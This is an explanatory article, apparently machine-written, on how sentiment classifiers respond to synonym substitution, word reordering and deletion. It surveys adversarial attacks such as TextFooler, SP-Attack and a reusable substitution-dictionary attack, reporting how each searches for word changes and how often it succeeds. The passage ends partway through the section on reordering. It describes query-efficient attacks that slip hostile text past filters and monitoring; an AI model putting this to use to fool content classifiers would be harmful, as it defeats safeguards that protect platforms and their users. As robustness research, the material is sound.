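# How sentiment classifiers cope with reordered words, deleted words and synonym substitution

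## Sentiment classifiers and the three ways of changing a review

Sentiment classification means working out from a text how favourable its writer is towards something, such as a film or a restaurant. A sentiment classifier is a program that does this. It takes a sequence of words and scores every label on a fixed list, and the label with the highest score is its answer. Researchers train the program on thousands of labelled texts, then measure its accuracy, the share of correct answers, on texts not used in training.

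A sentiment classifier's accuracy on unaltered reviews does not measure how well it handles altered ones. Three kinds of change are considered here: synonym substitution, word reordering and word deletion. They often occur innocently, as when one writer uses "decent" where another would use "good", gives the verdict before the reasons, or leaves out many of the small words. Some people also make them deliberately to get a text past an automatic filter. The classifier's answer should sometimes stay the same after a change and sometimes not, which is much of the difficulty. Most experiments that compare the three changes directly date from 2021 to 2023, so they concern the classifiers of those years and not the large language models of 2026.

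### Labels and datasets

The simplest set of labels is positive and negative. A five-class set adds very negative, neutral and very positive. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a dataset of 11,855 sentences from film reviews that comes in both versions. Crowd workers rated the sentences, and the phrases inside them, on a slider with 25 positions. Most workers put the slider at one of five points, so the researchers merged the positions into five classes to make SST-5, which has 2,210 test sentences. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences, about a fifth of the total, and has 1,821 test sentences.

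Accuracy depends heavily on the number of labels. Socher and colleagues' best network got 45.7% of the test sentences right with five labels (SST-5) and 85.4% with two (SST-2). Blind guessing among equally common labels would give 20% and 50%. Softening "wonderful" to "fine" can change a sentence's SST-5 label without changing its SST-2 label.

The other datasets consist of whole reviews. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, collected 50,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB), half of them positive (a score of 7 or more out of 10) and half negative (4 or less). Yelp reviews have one to five stars, which researchers either use as five labels or reduce to two. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, for instance, treated four stars or more as positive and two or fewer as negative, and kept only the shorter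 reviews. The Amazon dataset contains positive and negative product reviews. Because the two-class versions of IMDB, Yelp and SST omit the middling cases, most of the texts in them are clearly positive or negative.

Length varies much more than subject. The averages below come from Xu and colleagues, *TraceNet* (Zhao and Ma, 2022) and *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023). A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark.

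| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | sentences from film reviews | five | 18 words (Zhao and Ma) |
| SST-2 | the same, without the neutral ones | two | about as short as SST-5 |
| Amazon | product reviews | two | 81 (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Yelp, five-class | business reviews | five | 155 tokens (Zhao and Ma) |
| Yelp, shortened | reviews of at most 50 or 200 tokens | two | 34 or 82 words (Xu and colleagues) |
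| IMDB | film reviews | two | 215 (Zhang and colleagues) |

### Three types of classifier

A bag-of-words model represents a text by the words it contains and ignores their order. In its simplest form, each word has a learned weight, positive for "wonderful" and negative for "dull", and the sum of the weights determines the label. Maas and colleagues reported that this method gets about 88% right on IMDB. Socher and colleagues found that it gets only 79% to 82% right on the single sentences of SST-2, which may contain none of the strong words, such as "awesome", that usually appear in a long review. The method's main weakness is negation. When Socher and colleagues tested 21 positive sentences and their negations, a model that counted pairs of neighbouring words detected the reversal in only 19% of cases, compared with 71% for their own network, which combines words into phrases according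 to the sentence's grammatical structure.

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes words one at a time. It first turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for words used in similar ways. It also keeps a running summary of the text so far, and at each new word, learned gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new word to add. The label is computed from these summaries. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, processes the text in both directions. Because each update depends on the ones before it, word order can affect the result.

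A pretrained transformer processes all the words in a text together. In each layer, a mechanism called attention turns every word's embedding into a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all the words, with the weights recalculated for each text. The network receives word order as separate information about each word's position. Developers first train the network on large amounts of ordinary text (for BERT, mainly by hiding words and training it to predict them), then fine-tune it by continuing the training on labelled reviews. RoBERTa and XLNet are closely related to BERT but are trained differently.

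Pretraining helps most visibly on the hard datasets. On SST-5, Zhao and Ma measured 45.0% for an LSTM, 52.0% for BERT, 55.2% for XLNet and 56.5% for RoBERTa. The models rank in the same order on five-class Yelp, from 57.1% to 67.7%. On IMDB, Zhang and colleagues got 86.2% from an LSTM and 91.5% from BERT, so their LSTM scored slightly below the bag-of-words result of 2011. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a classifier can do fairly well on long reviews without using word order.

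### The operations

Write a review as a sequence of words x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Zhang and colleagues give formal definitions of the ways to change it, and in slightly simplified form they are these:

- Synonym substitution produces a sequence x′₁, …, x′ₙ in which each x′ᵢ is either xᵢ itself or a synonym of xᵢ. Length and order stay as they were.
- Word reordering puts the old word number r(i) at position i, where r(1), …, r(n) are the numbers from 1 to n in some order. The words themselves stay the same.
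- Word deletion removes the words at m chosen positions and closes the gaps. The other n − m words keep their relative order.

There is a fourth operation, word insertion, which adds m new words and makes the text longer. Many of the same experiments include it.

The definition of substitution depends heavily on what counts as a synonym. A program usually finds synonyms by looking for words with nearby embeddings, which reflect use in similar contexts. "Good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts, as in "the film was good" and "the film was bad". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) point out in *The King is Naked* that the two words can therefore lie close together, so an automatic synonym finder may return an antonym.

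Even a short review can be changed in many ways. A review of six words has 6! = 720 possible orders, and there are 62 ways to delete at least one word while keeping at least one. If each word has four synonyms, there are 5⁶ − 1 = 15,624 ways to replace at least one word. At 18 words, the average for SST-5, there are more than six quadrillion possible orders. Nobody tests all these changes, and the results depend heavily on which ones an experimenter picks.

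### One review, changed three ways

The review "The acting is good, not bad" has a positive label and six words, with "good" as x₄, "not" as x₅ and "bad" as x₆.

Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the review to "The acting is decent, not bad". That is fainter praise, but any reader choosing between positive and negative would still call it positive. With five labels, the right choice could be debatable. Xu and colleagues mention replacing "good" with "tolerable" as a single-word change that can reverse a sentence's sentiment.

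Exchanging "good" and "bad" in "The acting is good, not bad" gives "The acting is bad, not good", which has the same words but the opposite label. A bag-of-words model gives both versions the same scores, so it must get one of them wrong. Other reorderings, such as "Not bad, the acting is good", leave the label positive.

Deleting "acting" from "The acting is good, not bad" leaves "The is good, not bad", which is ungrammatical but clearly positive. Deleting "not" leaves "The acting is good, bad", and a reader can only guess the sentiment. Deleting both "good" and "not" leaves "The acting is bad", a fluent negative review.

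A change is label-preserving if a human reader would still give the text its original label. The example shows that the type of operation does not determine this. Synonym substitution is meant to keep the meaning, and mostly will if the words are well chosen. Reordering and deletion are not designed to do so, so an experimenter has to check the results or restrict which words can be moved or deleted. Xu and colleagues argue that people have to do the checking, because whether a text keeps its label is inherently a human judgement. In their study, crowd workers saw only the changed text and marked its sentiment as positive, negative or "cannot tell". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska describe an idealised version of this judge, which correctly labels every text that expresses a verdict on the film and rejects everything else, such as a recipe for mushroom risotto. An ordinary classifier cannot reject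 a text, so it has to give even "The acting is good, bad" a label.

A classifier is oversensitive when its answer changes although the correct label has not, as when replacing "good" with "decent" changes its answer to negative. It is undersensitive when its answer stays the same although the correct label has changed or the text no longer makes sense. The bag-of-words model that gives the same answer for "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" is undersensitive to that reordering. A classifier can have both faults, since they concern different changed texts. Researchers in automated essay scoring use a similar pair of terms, with "overstable" close in meaning to "undersensitive". *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) reports that adding as few as three tokens could raise or lower the scores of about 99% of essays. Sentiment experiments mostly test for oversensitivity, which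 is easier to measure because the tester can keep the old label and count how often the answer changes.

### Random changes and searched attacks

An experimenter can choose changes without using the classifier, for example by shuffling all the words or deleting a third of them at random. This measures average sensitivity, or roughly how much accidental damage to a text affects the classifier. Zhao and Ma tested mainly in this way. A searched attack instead queries the classifier repeatedly, or uses its gradients (the rates at which its scores respond to small changes in the input), until it finds a change that flips the classifier's answer. This measures something closer to worst-case sensitivity.

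Random deletion and an exhaustive search can give very different results for the same classifier. Suppose an 18-word sentence contains exactly one word whose deletion flips the answer. A single random deletion removes that word 1 time in 18, or about 6% of the time, while a search that tries every position always finds it. A reader who saw only one of these figures would badly misjudge the classifier.

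### Measures

Two measures recur. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly after the change. Attack success rate is the share of texts first classified correctly whose classification the attack flips. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) defines an adversarial example as a correctly classified text altered in a way that a human annotator does not notice.

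Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test reviews correctly, and an attack then makes it mislabel 36 of those 90. The attack success rate is 36/90 = 40%. The classifier still labels 54 reviews correctly, so its accuracy under attack is 54/100 = 54%. Accuracy under attack equals the original accuracy times the share of attacks that fail, here 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. If a weaker classifier starts with 50 correct answers and loses 20, the success rate is also 40%, but accuracy under attack is only 30%. This matters when comparing a five-class test with a two-class one, because five-class accuracy starts low.

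Papers do not always use these names. Zhang and colleagues report an "attack accuracy", which is the number of failed attacks divided by the number attempted. If the attack attempts only the 90 correctly labelled reviews in the invented set, attack accuracy is 54/90 = 60%. This is higher than the 54% accuracy after the change, although both figures describe the same result. Random changes also sometimes correct a wrong answer. If a random shuffle broke 36 correct answers and corrected 3 wrong ones, accuracy after the change would be 57%.

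Both measures also treat the old label as correct. Suppose that 6 of the 36 flipped reviews had reversed their meaning, as in "The acting is bad, not good". The measures would count those six as failures even though the classifier was right to change its answer, and an undersensitive classifier that stuck to "positive" would have scored better. The resulting error may be small for careful synonym substitution but could be large for shuffling and heavy deletion, and its size can't be determined from scores based on the old labels.

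All of these figures depend on the change budget, which is how much of a text may be changed. Zhao and Ma allowed a third of the words for their random deletions and replacements, which is 6 words in an average SST-5 sentence and would be about 72 in an average IMDB review. Other experiments allow only one word. Budgets for different operations are also not directly comparable, because swapping two words moves only those two, while deleting the first word of a review shifts the position of every word after it.

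Changing a single word can be enough to mislead a sentiment classifier. Xu and colleagues tested a BiLSTM with an added attention layer using HotFlip, a gradient-based search that replaces words. On film-review sentences averaging 22 words, changing one word cut accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%. On shortened Yelp reviews, it lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points at an average length of 34 words and about 7 points at 82. Length alone cannot explain these differences, because accuracy fell more on the longer Yelp reviews than on the shorter ones. Xu and colleagues also point to the amount of training data, about 8,000 film sentences compared with 407,000 and 2 million Yelp reviews, and to the vaguer language of film critics, who are less likely than restaurant customers to use decisive words such as "awful".

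## Synonym substitution: how the attacks work and whether meaning survives

A synonym substitution attack searches for replacement words that push a classifier towards a wrong label, under constraints meant to reject any replacement that alters the meaning. Without such constraints, changing the classifier's answer would prove little. The search has worked very well since 2019, but researchers still disagree about whether the constraints work, and success rates depend heavily on how strict the constraints are.

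### TextFooler step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that later researchers have used as a benchmark. The attacker only submits texts to the classifier and reads the label and scores it returns, without needing its gradients or any knowledge of its design.

The program starts by ranking the words of the review. It deletes one word at a time and measures how far the score of the correct label falls. The importance of a word w is

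I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w),

where F(X) is the classifier's score for the correct label on text X. If the deletion alone flips the answer, the program adds the rise in the score of the new label. Suppose a classifier scores "The acting is decent and the plot gripping" at 0.90 for positive and 0.10 for negative. If deleting "gripping" lowers the positive score to 0.60, its importance is 0.30. If deleting "decent" lowers the positive score to 0.40, the answer becomes negative with a score of 0.60, so "decent" gets 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00. These deletions serve only to find the salient words, and the final text has as many words as the original. The program then strikes stop words such as "the" and "when" off the list, because replacing them tends to ruin the grammar.

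The program starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 candidate replacements with similar embeddings. It uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which their developers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, so "bad" should no longer be close to "good". The program measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Jin and colleagues give the minimum similarity for a candidate as 0.7, though later papers on the attack give it as 0.5.

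A candidate must be the same part of speech as the original word, and the changed sentence must stay close to the original according to the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into a single list of numbers. The program tries each candidate that passes both tests on the classifier. If any of them changes its answer, the program picks the one among those that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's score the most and moves to the next word in the ranking, without revisiting earlier choices.

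One of the paper's examples is a negative sentence about characters "cast in impossibly contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed an LSTM's classification from negative to positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked three classifiers with 1,000 test texts from each dataset. The CNN in the table is a convolutional neural network, which looks for informative sequences of three to five words. The MR dataset contains single sentences from film reviews, averaging 20 words, each with one of two labels.

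| Dataset | Classifier | Original accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | CNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% |
| MR | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| MR | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| IMDB | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% |
| IMDB | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

BERT resisted the attack best, but its accuracy still fell to 11.5% and 13.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Against BERT, the attack changed only three or four words in an average MR sentence and about 13 in an average IMDB review. It changed a smaller share of the words in the longer IMDB reviews but needed 1,134 queries to BERT per review, compared with 166 per MR sentence.

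Much of the attack's effect comes from how it ranks words for replacement. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT's accuracy on MR fell only to 68.3%, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. The program still chose each replacement by querying the classifier, so only the choice of which words to replace was random.

### Where other attacks get their replacements

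PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), also from 2019, takes its candidate replacements from WordNet, a database of English words with their senses and synonyms. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, 2025) describes the attack's ranking of words as a combination of word saliency and classification probability. A word ranks high when it matters to the classification and replacing it changes the probability a lot. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) notes that PWWS applies no check on meaning beyond using WordNet.

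BAE (2020) and CLARE (2021) get candidate words from a masked language model, a network trained like BERT to guess missing words. The attack picks a position in the review, and the model predicts words that fit there. BAE takes BERT's 50 most likely words. CLARE uses a compressed version of RoBERTa and keeps every word with a probability above 0.005. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) reports that this leaves 42 candidates on average. Both attacks then discard candidates that change the sentence encoder's output too much. BAE requires a similarity of at least 0.936, while CLARE requires only 0.7.

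As with ordinary embeddings, words that fit the same context can be antonyms, so the attack relies almost entirely on the sentence encoder to preserve meaning.

### Attacks that change one word

Attacks that are allowed to change many words often succeed by changing just one. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, ran several attacks on a BERT classifier with 87.7% accuracy on MR and counted how many of the successful ones had changed only one word. They accepted an attack as successful only if the sentence encoder gave the new sentence a similarity to the original above 0.8. They also had people check whether the altered sentences kept their original label, except for those produced by BAE.

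| Attack on MR | Attack success rate | Successful attacks that changed one word | Sentences that kept their label, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 72.4% | 49.2% | 69% |
| BAE | 41.3% | 66.6% | – |
| CLARE | 90.0% | 66.2% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 93.5% | 100% | 93% |

Multiplying the middle two columns gives the share of correctly classified sentences that each attack flipped with one word: about 36% for TextFooler, 27% for BAE and 60% for CLARE.

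SP-Attack, the researchers' own method, changes only one word. It uses a measure they call a word's flip capability, the share of correctly classified sentences that the classifier labels differently when that word replaces one of the original words. For MR they computed this exactly by trying every word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 at every position, which took 115 hours on a graphics processor. The average word could flip about 16% of the sentences. Some of these flips are legitimate, since a positive sentence that gains the word "terrible" may deserve a new label. But 95% of the words could flip at least 12.4% of the sentences, and that many words can't all be like "terrible". The most powerful 0.1% could flip as many as 49.4%.

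SP-Attack tries the 50 most powerful words at each position in a sentence, gathers up to 50 versions that flip the classifier's answer, and outputs the one with the best combined score for similarity and fluency. Finding the powerful words quickly requires the classifier's gradients, so someone with inside access has to prepare the list. SP-Attack doesn't look for synonyms, so it isn't strictly a synonym substitution attack. Even so, its sentences kept their label more often than those of TextFooler, which does look for synonyms. Changing few words may preserve the label better than changing several, even when each replacement is chosen carefully.

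### Which words the attacks replace

Attacks on sentiment classifiers mostly target words other than adjectives of praise and blame. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022), in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, examined altered IMDB reviews aimed at a RoBERTa classifier. Four programs had altered some of the reviews, and 43 crowd workers had altered others by hand. The researchers kept only the reviews whose sentiment a separate group of crowd workers judged to be unchanged, then looked up each replaced word in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words with positive or negative values.

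The share of replaced words that were in the lexicon ranged from only 16.5% for BAE to 22.9% for the human attackers, with TextFooler at 19.8%. For most of the programs, even fewer of the replacements had a sentiment value, with 14.2% for TextFooler and just 4.3% for BAE. The human attackers replaced sentiment words with other sentiment words much more often, at 20.7%. All the attackers tended to choose rarer words than the originals, such as "galling" for "annoying", but the humans did so less.

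Whether these percentages are low depends on how common sentiment words are in the reviews. If one word in ten in a typical review has a sentiment value, an attack that picks such words 20% of the time is choosing them at twice the rate expected by chance. A lexicon also misses words whose sentiment depends on context, such as "contrived". Still, about four out of five replaced words had no listed sentiment, and the classifier's output changed anyway. This suggests that the classifier relies on many words that a reader would not consider part of the reviewer's verdict.

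A clumsy synonym for "plot" or "situations" can make a sentence nonsensical without changing whether it praises or criticizes. A substitution can therefore preserve the sentiment label without preserving the meaning, and much of the disagreement over these attacks comes from testing one and drawing conclusions about the other.

### Whether the replacements are synonyms

Jin and colleagues asked native English speakers to label a mixture of original and altered MR sentences, with the altered ones taken from 100 attacks on the LSTM. The labels for the two versions agreed 92% of the time. The speakers also judged whether each altered sentence was similar to its source (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and the scores averaged 0.91. They rated the grammar of the altered sentences nearly as high as that of the originals, at 4.01 out of 5 compared with 4.22.

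In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) objected to the question about similarity because two sentences that share most of their words look similar whatever they mean. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and set the pass mark at 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28, close to "not sure". Texts from GeneticAttack, an older method that improves its replacements over many generations, averaged 2.70.

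Some of the altered sentences are bad enough to explain these scores. In one, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A classifier that switches from positive to negative on that sentence is arguably right, but the change still counts as a successful attack. In another, "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction", which is odd but hardly negative. For half of TextFooler's outputs, an automatic grammar checker found more errors than in the original text. When Morris and colleagues mixed real and altered MR sentences, people could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

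Hauser and colleagues reported the harshest figure, concluding that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BAE and BERT-Attack (which also takes its candidates from BERT) on two BERT classifiers, one for short Yelp reviews and one for the topics of news stories. They showed crowd workers 100 replacements from each attack, each with a few words of context and the changed word highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the change preserved the fragment's meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 5 meant "somewhat agree". The share of replacements that scored above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE.

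Those are ratings of single replacements, and most attacks make several. Hauser and colleagues called an attack valid only if every replacement in it was valid, and estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ,

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of replacements that people accept. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two words has a 5.8% chance, and one that changes three has a 1.4% chance. Summed over the actual numbers of changed words, this gave about 4% for TextFooler and about 1% for BAE, which is where the range of 96% to 99% comes from.

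The figure of 96% of reviews ruined is therefore an extrapolation and doesn't come from people reading whole reviews. The formula assumes that the replacements in a review are independent. Hauser and colleagues admit that they aren't, but argue that the estimate is generous to the attacks, since a reader who sees several changes together is less likely to accept them. However, if good replacements cluster in some reviews and bad ones in others, more reviews will contain only good ones than the formula predicts. The result also depends on how many words an attack changes. In the 2024 experiment, 49.2% of TextFooler's successes on MR changed one word. At an acceptance rate of 24%, valid one-word attacks alone would make up about 12% of all its successes there. That is three times the published estimate, but still low for a method that is supposed to use synonyms.

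Chiang and Lee looked for the cause in the lists of candidate replacements. WordNet groups synonyms by sense. For "recommend" as used in "I highly recommend it", it lists "commend", and for "recommend" meaning to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS takes candidates from every sense, so it may well produce "I highly urge it". They examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier of news topics, which replaced 26,600 words in total. Only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense. About 75% were synonyms in a wrong sense, and most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a noun made from a verb.

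The other sources of candidates did worse. Chiang and Lee took words that TextFooler had replaced, generated 30 candidates for each word by each method, and used WordNet to classify them. The counter-fitted embeddings supplied an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense, and 1.55 other forms of the same word. BERT's guesses for a hidden word contained an average of 0.08 synonyms in the right sense and occasionally an antonym. For each method, on average, more than 27 of the 30 candidates had no relation to the original word in WordNet.

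The filters don't make up for this. Cosine similarity between counter-fitted embeddings separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it is poor at separating synonyms in the right sense from those in the wrong sense. The sentence encoder barely detects either kind of mistake. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the similarity score fell about as much as when they used proper synonyms, probably because the encoder mostly measures how many words two sentences share.

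WordNet is a strict standard, however, because a near-synonym it does not list counts as a failure. Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate the large group of unrelated candidates. Their detailed figures come from news stories, although they report that further checks on other datasets and classifiers support the same conclusions.

### Success rates under stricter constraints

Tighter constraints make the attacks less successful, as we would expect if bad replacements account for much of their success. Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search but added a grammar checker and raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, values they derived from human ratings. The table gives the results on BERT, along with the average agreement that the altered texts preserved their meaning.

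| Dataset | TextFooler: success | TextFooler: meaning kept (1–5) | Stricter version: success | Stricter version: meaning kept (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 3.41 | 13.9% | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 3.05 | 5.3% | 3.94 |
| MR | 86.6% | 3.37 | 10.6% | 4.18 |

An attack with a success rate of 10.6% would lower a BERT model's accuracy on MR from 86.0% to about 77%, whereas the original attack lowered it to 11.5%.

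The constraint on the similarity of individual words limits attacks the most. When Morris and colleagues dropped it and kept the others, the success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%. Dropping the sentence constraint raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the grammar checker only to 11.6%. They also found that TextFooler had appeared to outperform GeneticAttack only because its constraints were lax. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack succeeded slightly more often, though it needed more than 40 times as many queries.

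Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original, so a review can change a lot through small steps that each pass the test. When they compared each version with the original at the same thresholds, the attack's success rate on short Yelp reviews fell from 90.5% to 49.2%. Raising the word threshold to 0.7 and the sentence threshold to 0.90 reduced it to 25.2%, and a word threshold of 0.8 reduced it to 11.1%. They thought the thresholds used by Morris and colleagues were too strict, because people had accepted many replacements that scored lower. None of the cutoffs they tried is obviously the right one, and the same attack on the same classifier succeeds between about a tenth and half of the time, depending on which defensible setting is used.

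The stricter version of TextFooler makes more grammatical errors than its grammar checker detects. According to Chiang and Lee, many of its surviving attacks change only the ending of a word, as when "oil market" becomes "oil marketed". High similarity thresholds favour such changes, and the checker misses most of them. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put about 4.4 verbs per text into the wrong form, the checker reported about one error.

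### The case for the attacks

The best reply to these criticisms is that a sentiment classifier has to find the label, and a text can keep its label even when a change alters some of its meaning or breaks its grammar. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT classifier correctly called "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" negative. When the stricter attack changed "film" to "films", the classifier called the sentence positive. The new sentence is slightly ungrammatical but still clearly negative, so the classifier failed by the definition of oversensitivity.

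The attacks look much more successful when a changed sentence has to keep only its label, not its meaning. If the sentences that people checked for Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues are typical, one can multiply each success rate on MR by the share of sentences that kept their label. This lowers TextFooler's rate from 72.4% to about 50%, CLARE's from 90.0% to about 75%, and SP-Attack's from 93.5% to about 87%. TextFooler's 50% is still almost five times the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues got by requiring the meaning to survive. The two figures can both be right because they measure different things. The 50% matters to someone who filters hostile reviews, because a clumsy sentence that slips through is still hostile, while the lower figure is the better guide to whether BERT can handle properly chosen synonyms.

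Some indirect evidence also suggests that a review's verdict usually survives. Jin and colleagues took altered IMDB reviews that had fooled one of their three classifiers and gave them to the other two, which still labelled between 75% and 90% of them correctly. If TextFooler had often reversed the verdict, the other classifiers should have changed their labels more often, although they might all have missed the same reversals.

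The label checks have weaknesses too. Judges gave 92% of TextFooler's altered sentences their original label in the 2019 test and 69% in the 2024 test. The two tests used different judges, and the 2019 sentences came from attacks on an LSTM, while the 2024 ones came from attacks on BERT, which takes more changes to fool. Judges who must choose between positive and negative, with no "cannot tell" option, will also label a garbled sentence from the one clear word left in it, or guess.

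The critics are right that the usual success rates overstate how often real synonyms mislead a classifier, and that "synonym substitution" only loosely describes what most of these programs do. But this doesn't show that BERT is robust. Even when constraints were strict enough for people to agree, on average, that the meaning had survived, the attacks changed BERT's classification of between 5% and 14% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly. That would be a surprisingly high error rate for a person reading the same texts.

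### A reusable dictionary of substitutions

The efficiency results from 2019 to 2022 are now out of date. TextFooler tests its replacements afresh for every review, and a service that monitors its users may notice hundreds of similar queries. An attack that Enhos and colleagues presented in December 2025 does most of this testing in advance. They took the 200 most frequent words in IMDB reviews, excluding stop words and names, ran a modified TextFooler on reviews containing each word, and recorded which replacements helped to change the classifier's prediction.

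Each replacement then gets a score, which rises with how much the replacement lowers the classifier's confidence, the share of its past uses that flipped the label, and its weight in a simple linear model fitted to imitate the classifier on similar texts. The score falls if the replacement distorts the meaning, as measured by BERT-based sentence embeddings. The method is adaptive because it also adds a bonus or penalty based on how the replacement performed in earlier attacks.

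The program uses separate dictionaries for turning positive reviews negative and negative reviews positive. Changing "brilliant" to "brainy" can make a positive review look negative to the classifier, but the reverse change doesn't reliably make a negative review look positive. Given a new review, the program applies the highest-scoring replacements until the classifier's answer flips or it has tried 30. It then undoes any replacements that weren't needed.

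After a practice run on 2,000 reviews, the attack changed BERT's classification of 99.7% of the IMDB reviews it had originally classified correctly, replacing 5.35% of the words and using 27.49 queries on average. Among the earlier attacks compared, the one with the fewest queries needed 39.26, and TextFooler needed 106.73. A dictionary built on a similar classifier worked nearly as well, with 99.29% success, so an attacker can prepare without querying the real target. Practice also lowered the average similarity between original and altered texts from 0.96 to 0.94, because the bonus for past success ignores meaning and can raise the ranking of a replacement that distorts the text.

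The target was a BERT classifier, an architecture from 2018, rather than a prompted large language model. It was probably also easy to fool. Enhos and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 reviews, although the IMDB training set has 25,000, and TextFooler succeeded against it 99% of the time, compared with 85% in the original experiments on BERT. The low number of queries is therefore better evidence of progress than the near-perfect success rate.

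Enhos and colleagues also had five native speakers who teach English label 100 of the altered texts as positive or negative. On average, the readers gave 95.6 of the 100 their original label, the best result for label preservation in any of these tests. They rated the altered texts' similarity to the originals at only 3.6 out of 5, and often described the sentences as clunky, unnatural or ungrammatical.

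## Changing the order of the words

Reordering tests how much a classifier depends on word order. By the usual measures, pretrained transformers cope well with reordering. When researchers shuffle all the words of a film-review sentence, the classifier still gives its original answer about five times in six. But people find most shuffled sentences incomprehensible, and some reorderings reverse the review's verdict, so the classifier shouldn't always keep its original answer. The experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and tested classifiers trained for a single task.

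### How far the words move

The mildest reordering swaps two neighbouring words. A larger one shuffles a short span and leaves the rest of the sentence alone, which is how Zhang and colleagues define a reordering attack. Shuffling n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) means cutting the whole sentence into chunks of two or three words and putting them in random order, keeping each chunk intact. A full shuffle puts all the individual words in random order, and a reversal puts them in reverse order.

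One way to compare these is to add up how many positions each word moves. If the old word number r(i) ends up at position i, the total displacement is

D = |r(1) − 1| + |r(2) − 2| + … + |r(n) − n|.

Swapping two neighbouring words moves each one position, so D = 2. Reversing an 18-word sentence moves the two outermost words 17 positions each, the next two 15 each, and so on down to 1, so D = 2 × (17 + 15 + … + 1) = 162. No other order of 18 words gives a higher D. After a full shuffle of n words, D averages (n² − 1)/3, or about 108 for 18 words.

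The table also shows how many of the 17 pairs of neighbouring words stay side by side in their original order. Displacement doesn't measure this, and it matters for phrases such as "not good". The figures for shuffles are averages over all possible outcomes.

| Change to an 18-word sentence | Total displacement | Neighbouring pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping two neighbours | 2 | 14 or 15 |
| Shuffling a span of four words | 5 | about 13 |
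| Shuffling three-word chunks | 105 | about 13 |
| Shuffling two-word chunks | 107 | about 10 |
| Full shuffle | 108 | about 1 |
| Reversal | 162 | 0 |

Shuffling chunks moves the words almost as far as a full shuffle but separates far fewer neighbours.

Neither number measures whether the label is still correct after reordering. In "The acting is good, not bad", swapping "good" and "bad" gives a displacement of only 4 but reverses the sentiment. Reordering the sentence to "Not bad, the acting is good" gives a displacement of 16, close to the maximum of 18 for six words, without changing the sentiment.

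### Shuffling sentences that the classifier gets right

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, tested how much classifiers depend on word order in seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. Six of the tasks have two labels. In the seventh, STS-B, the model rates how similar two sentences are on a scale from 0 to 5. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, and averaged their results.

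They started from each task's development set, the labelled examples held back from training. They kept only examples where the text to be shuffled was a single sentence of more than three tokens, then removed those the classifier labelled incorrectly. Finally, they dropped random examples from the more common label until both labels were equally frequent. For RoBERTa on SST-2, this reduced 872 sentences to 804. Because of this filtering, the classifier's accuracy on the selected sentences before shuffling is 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

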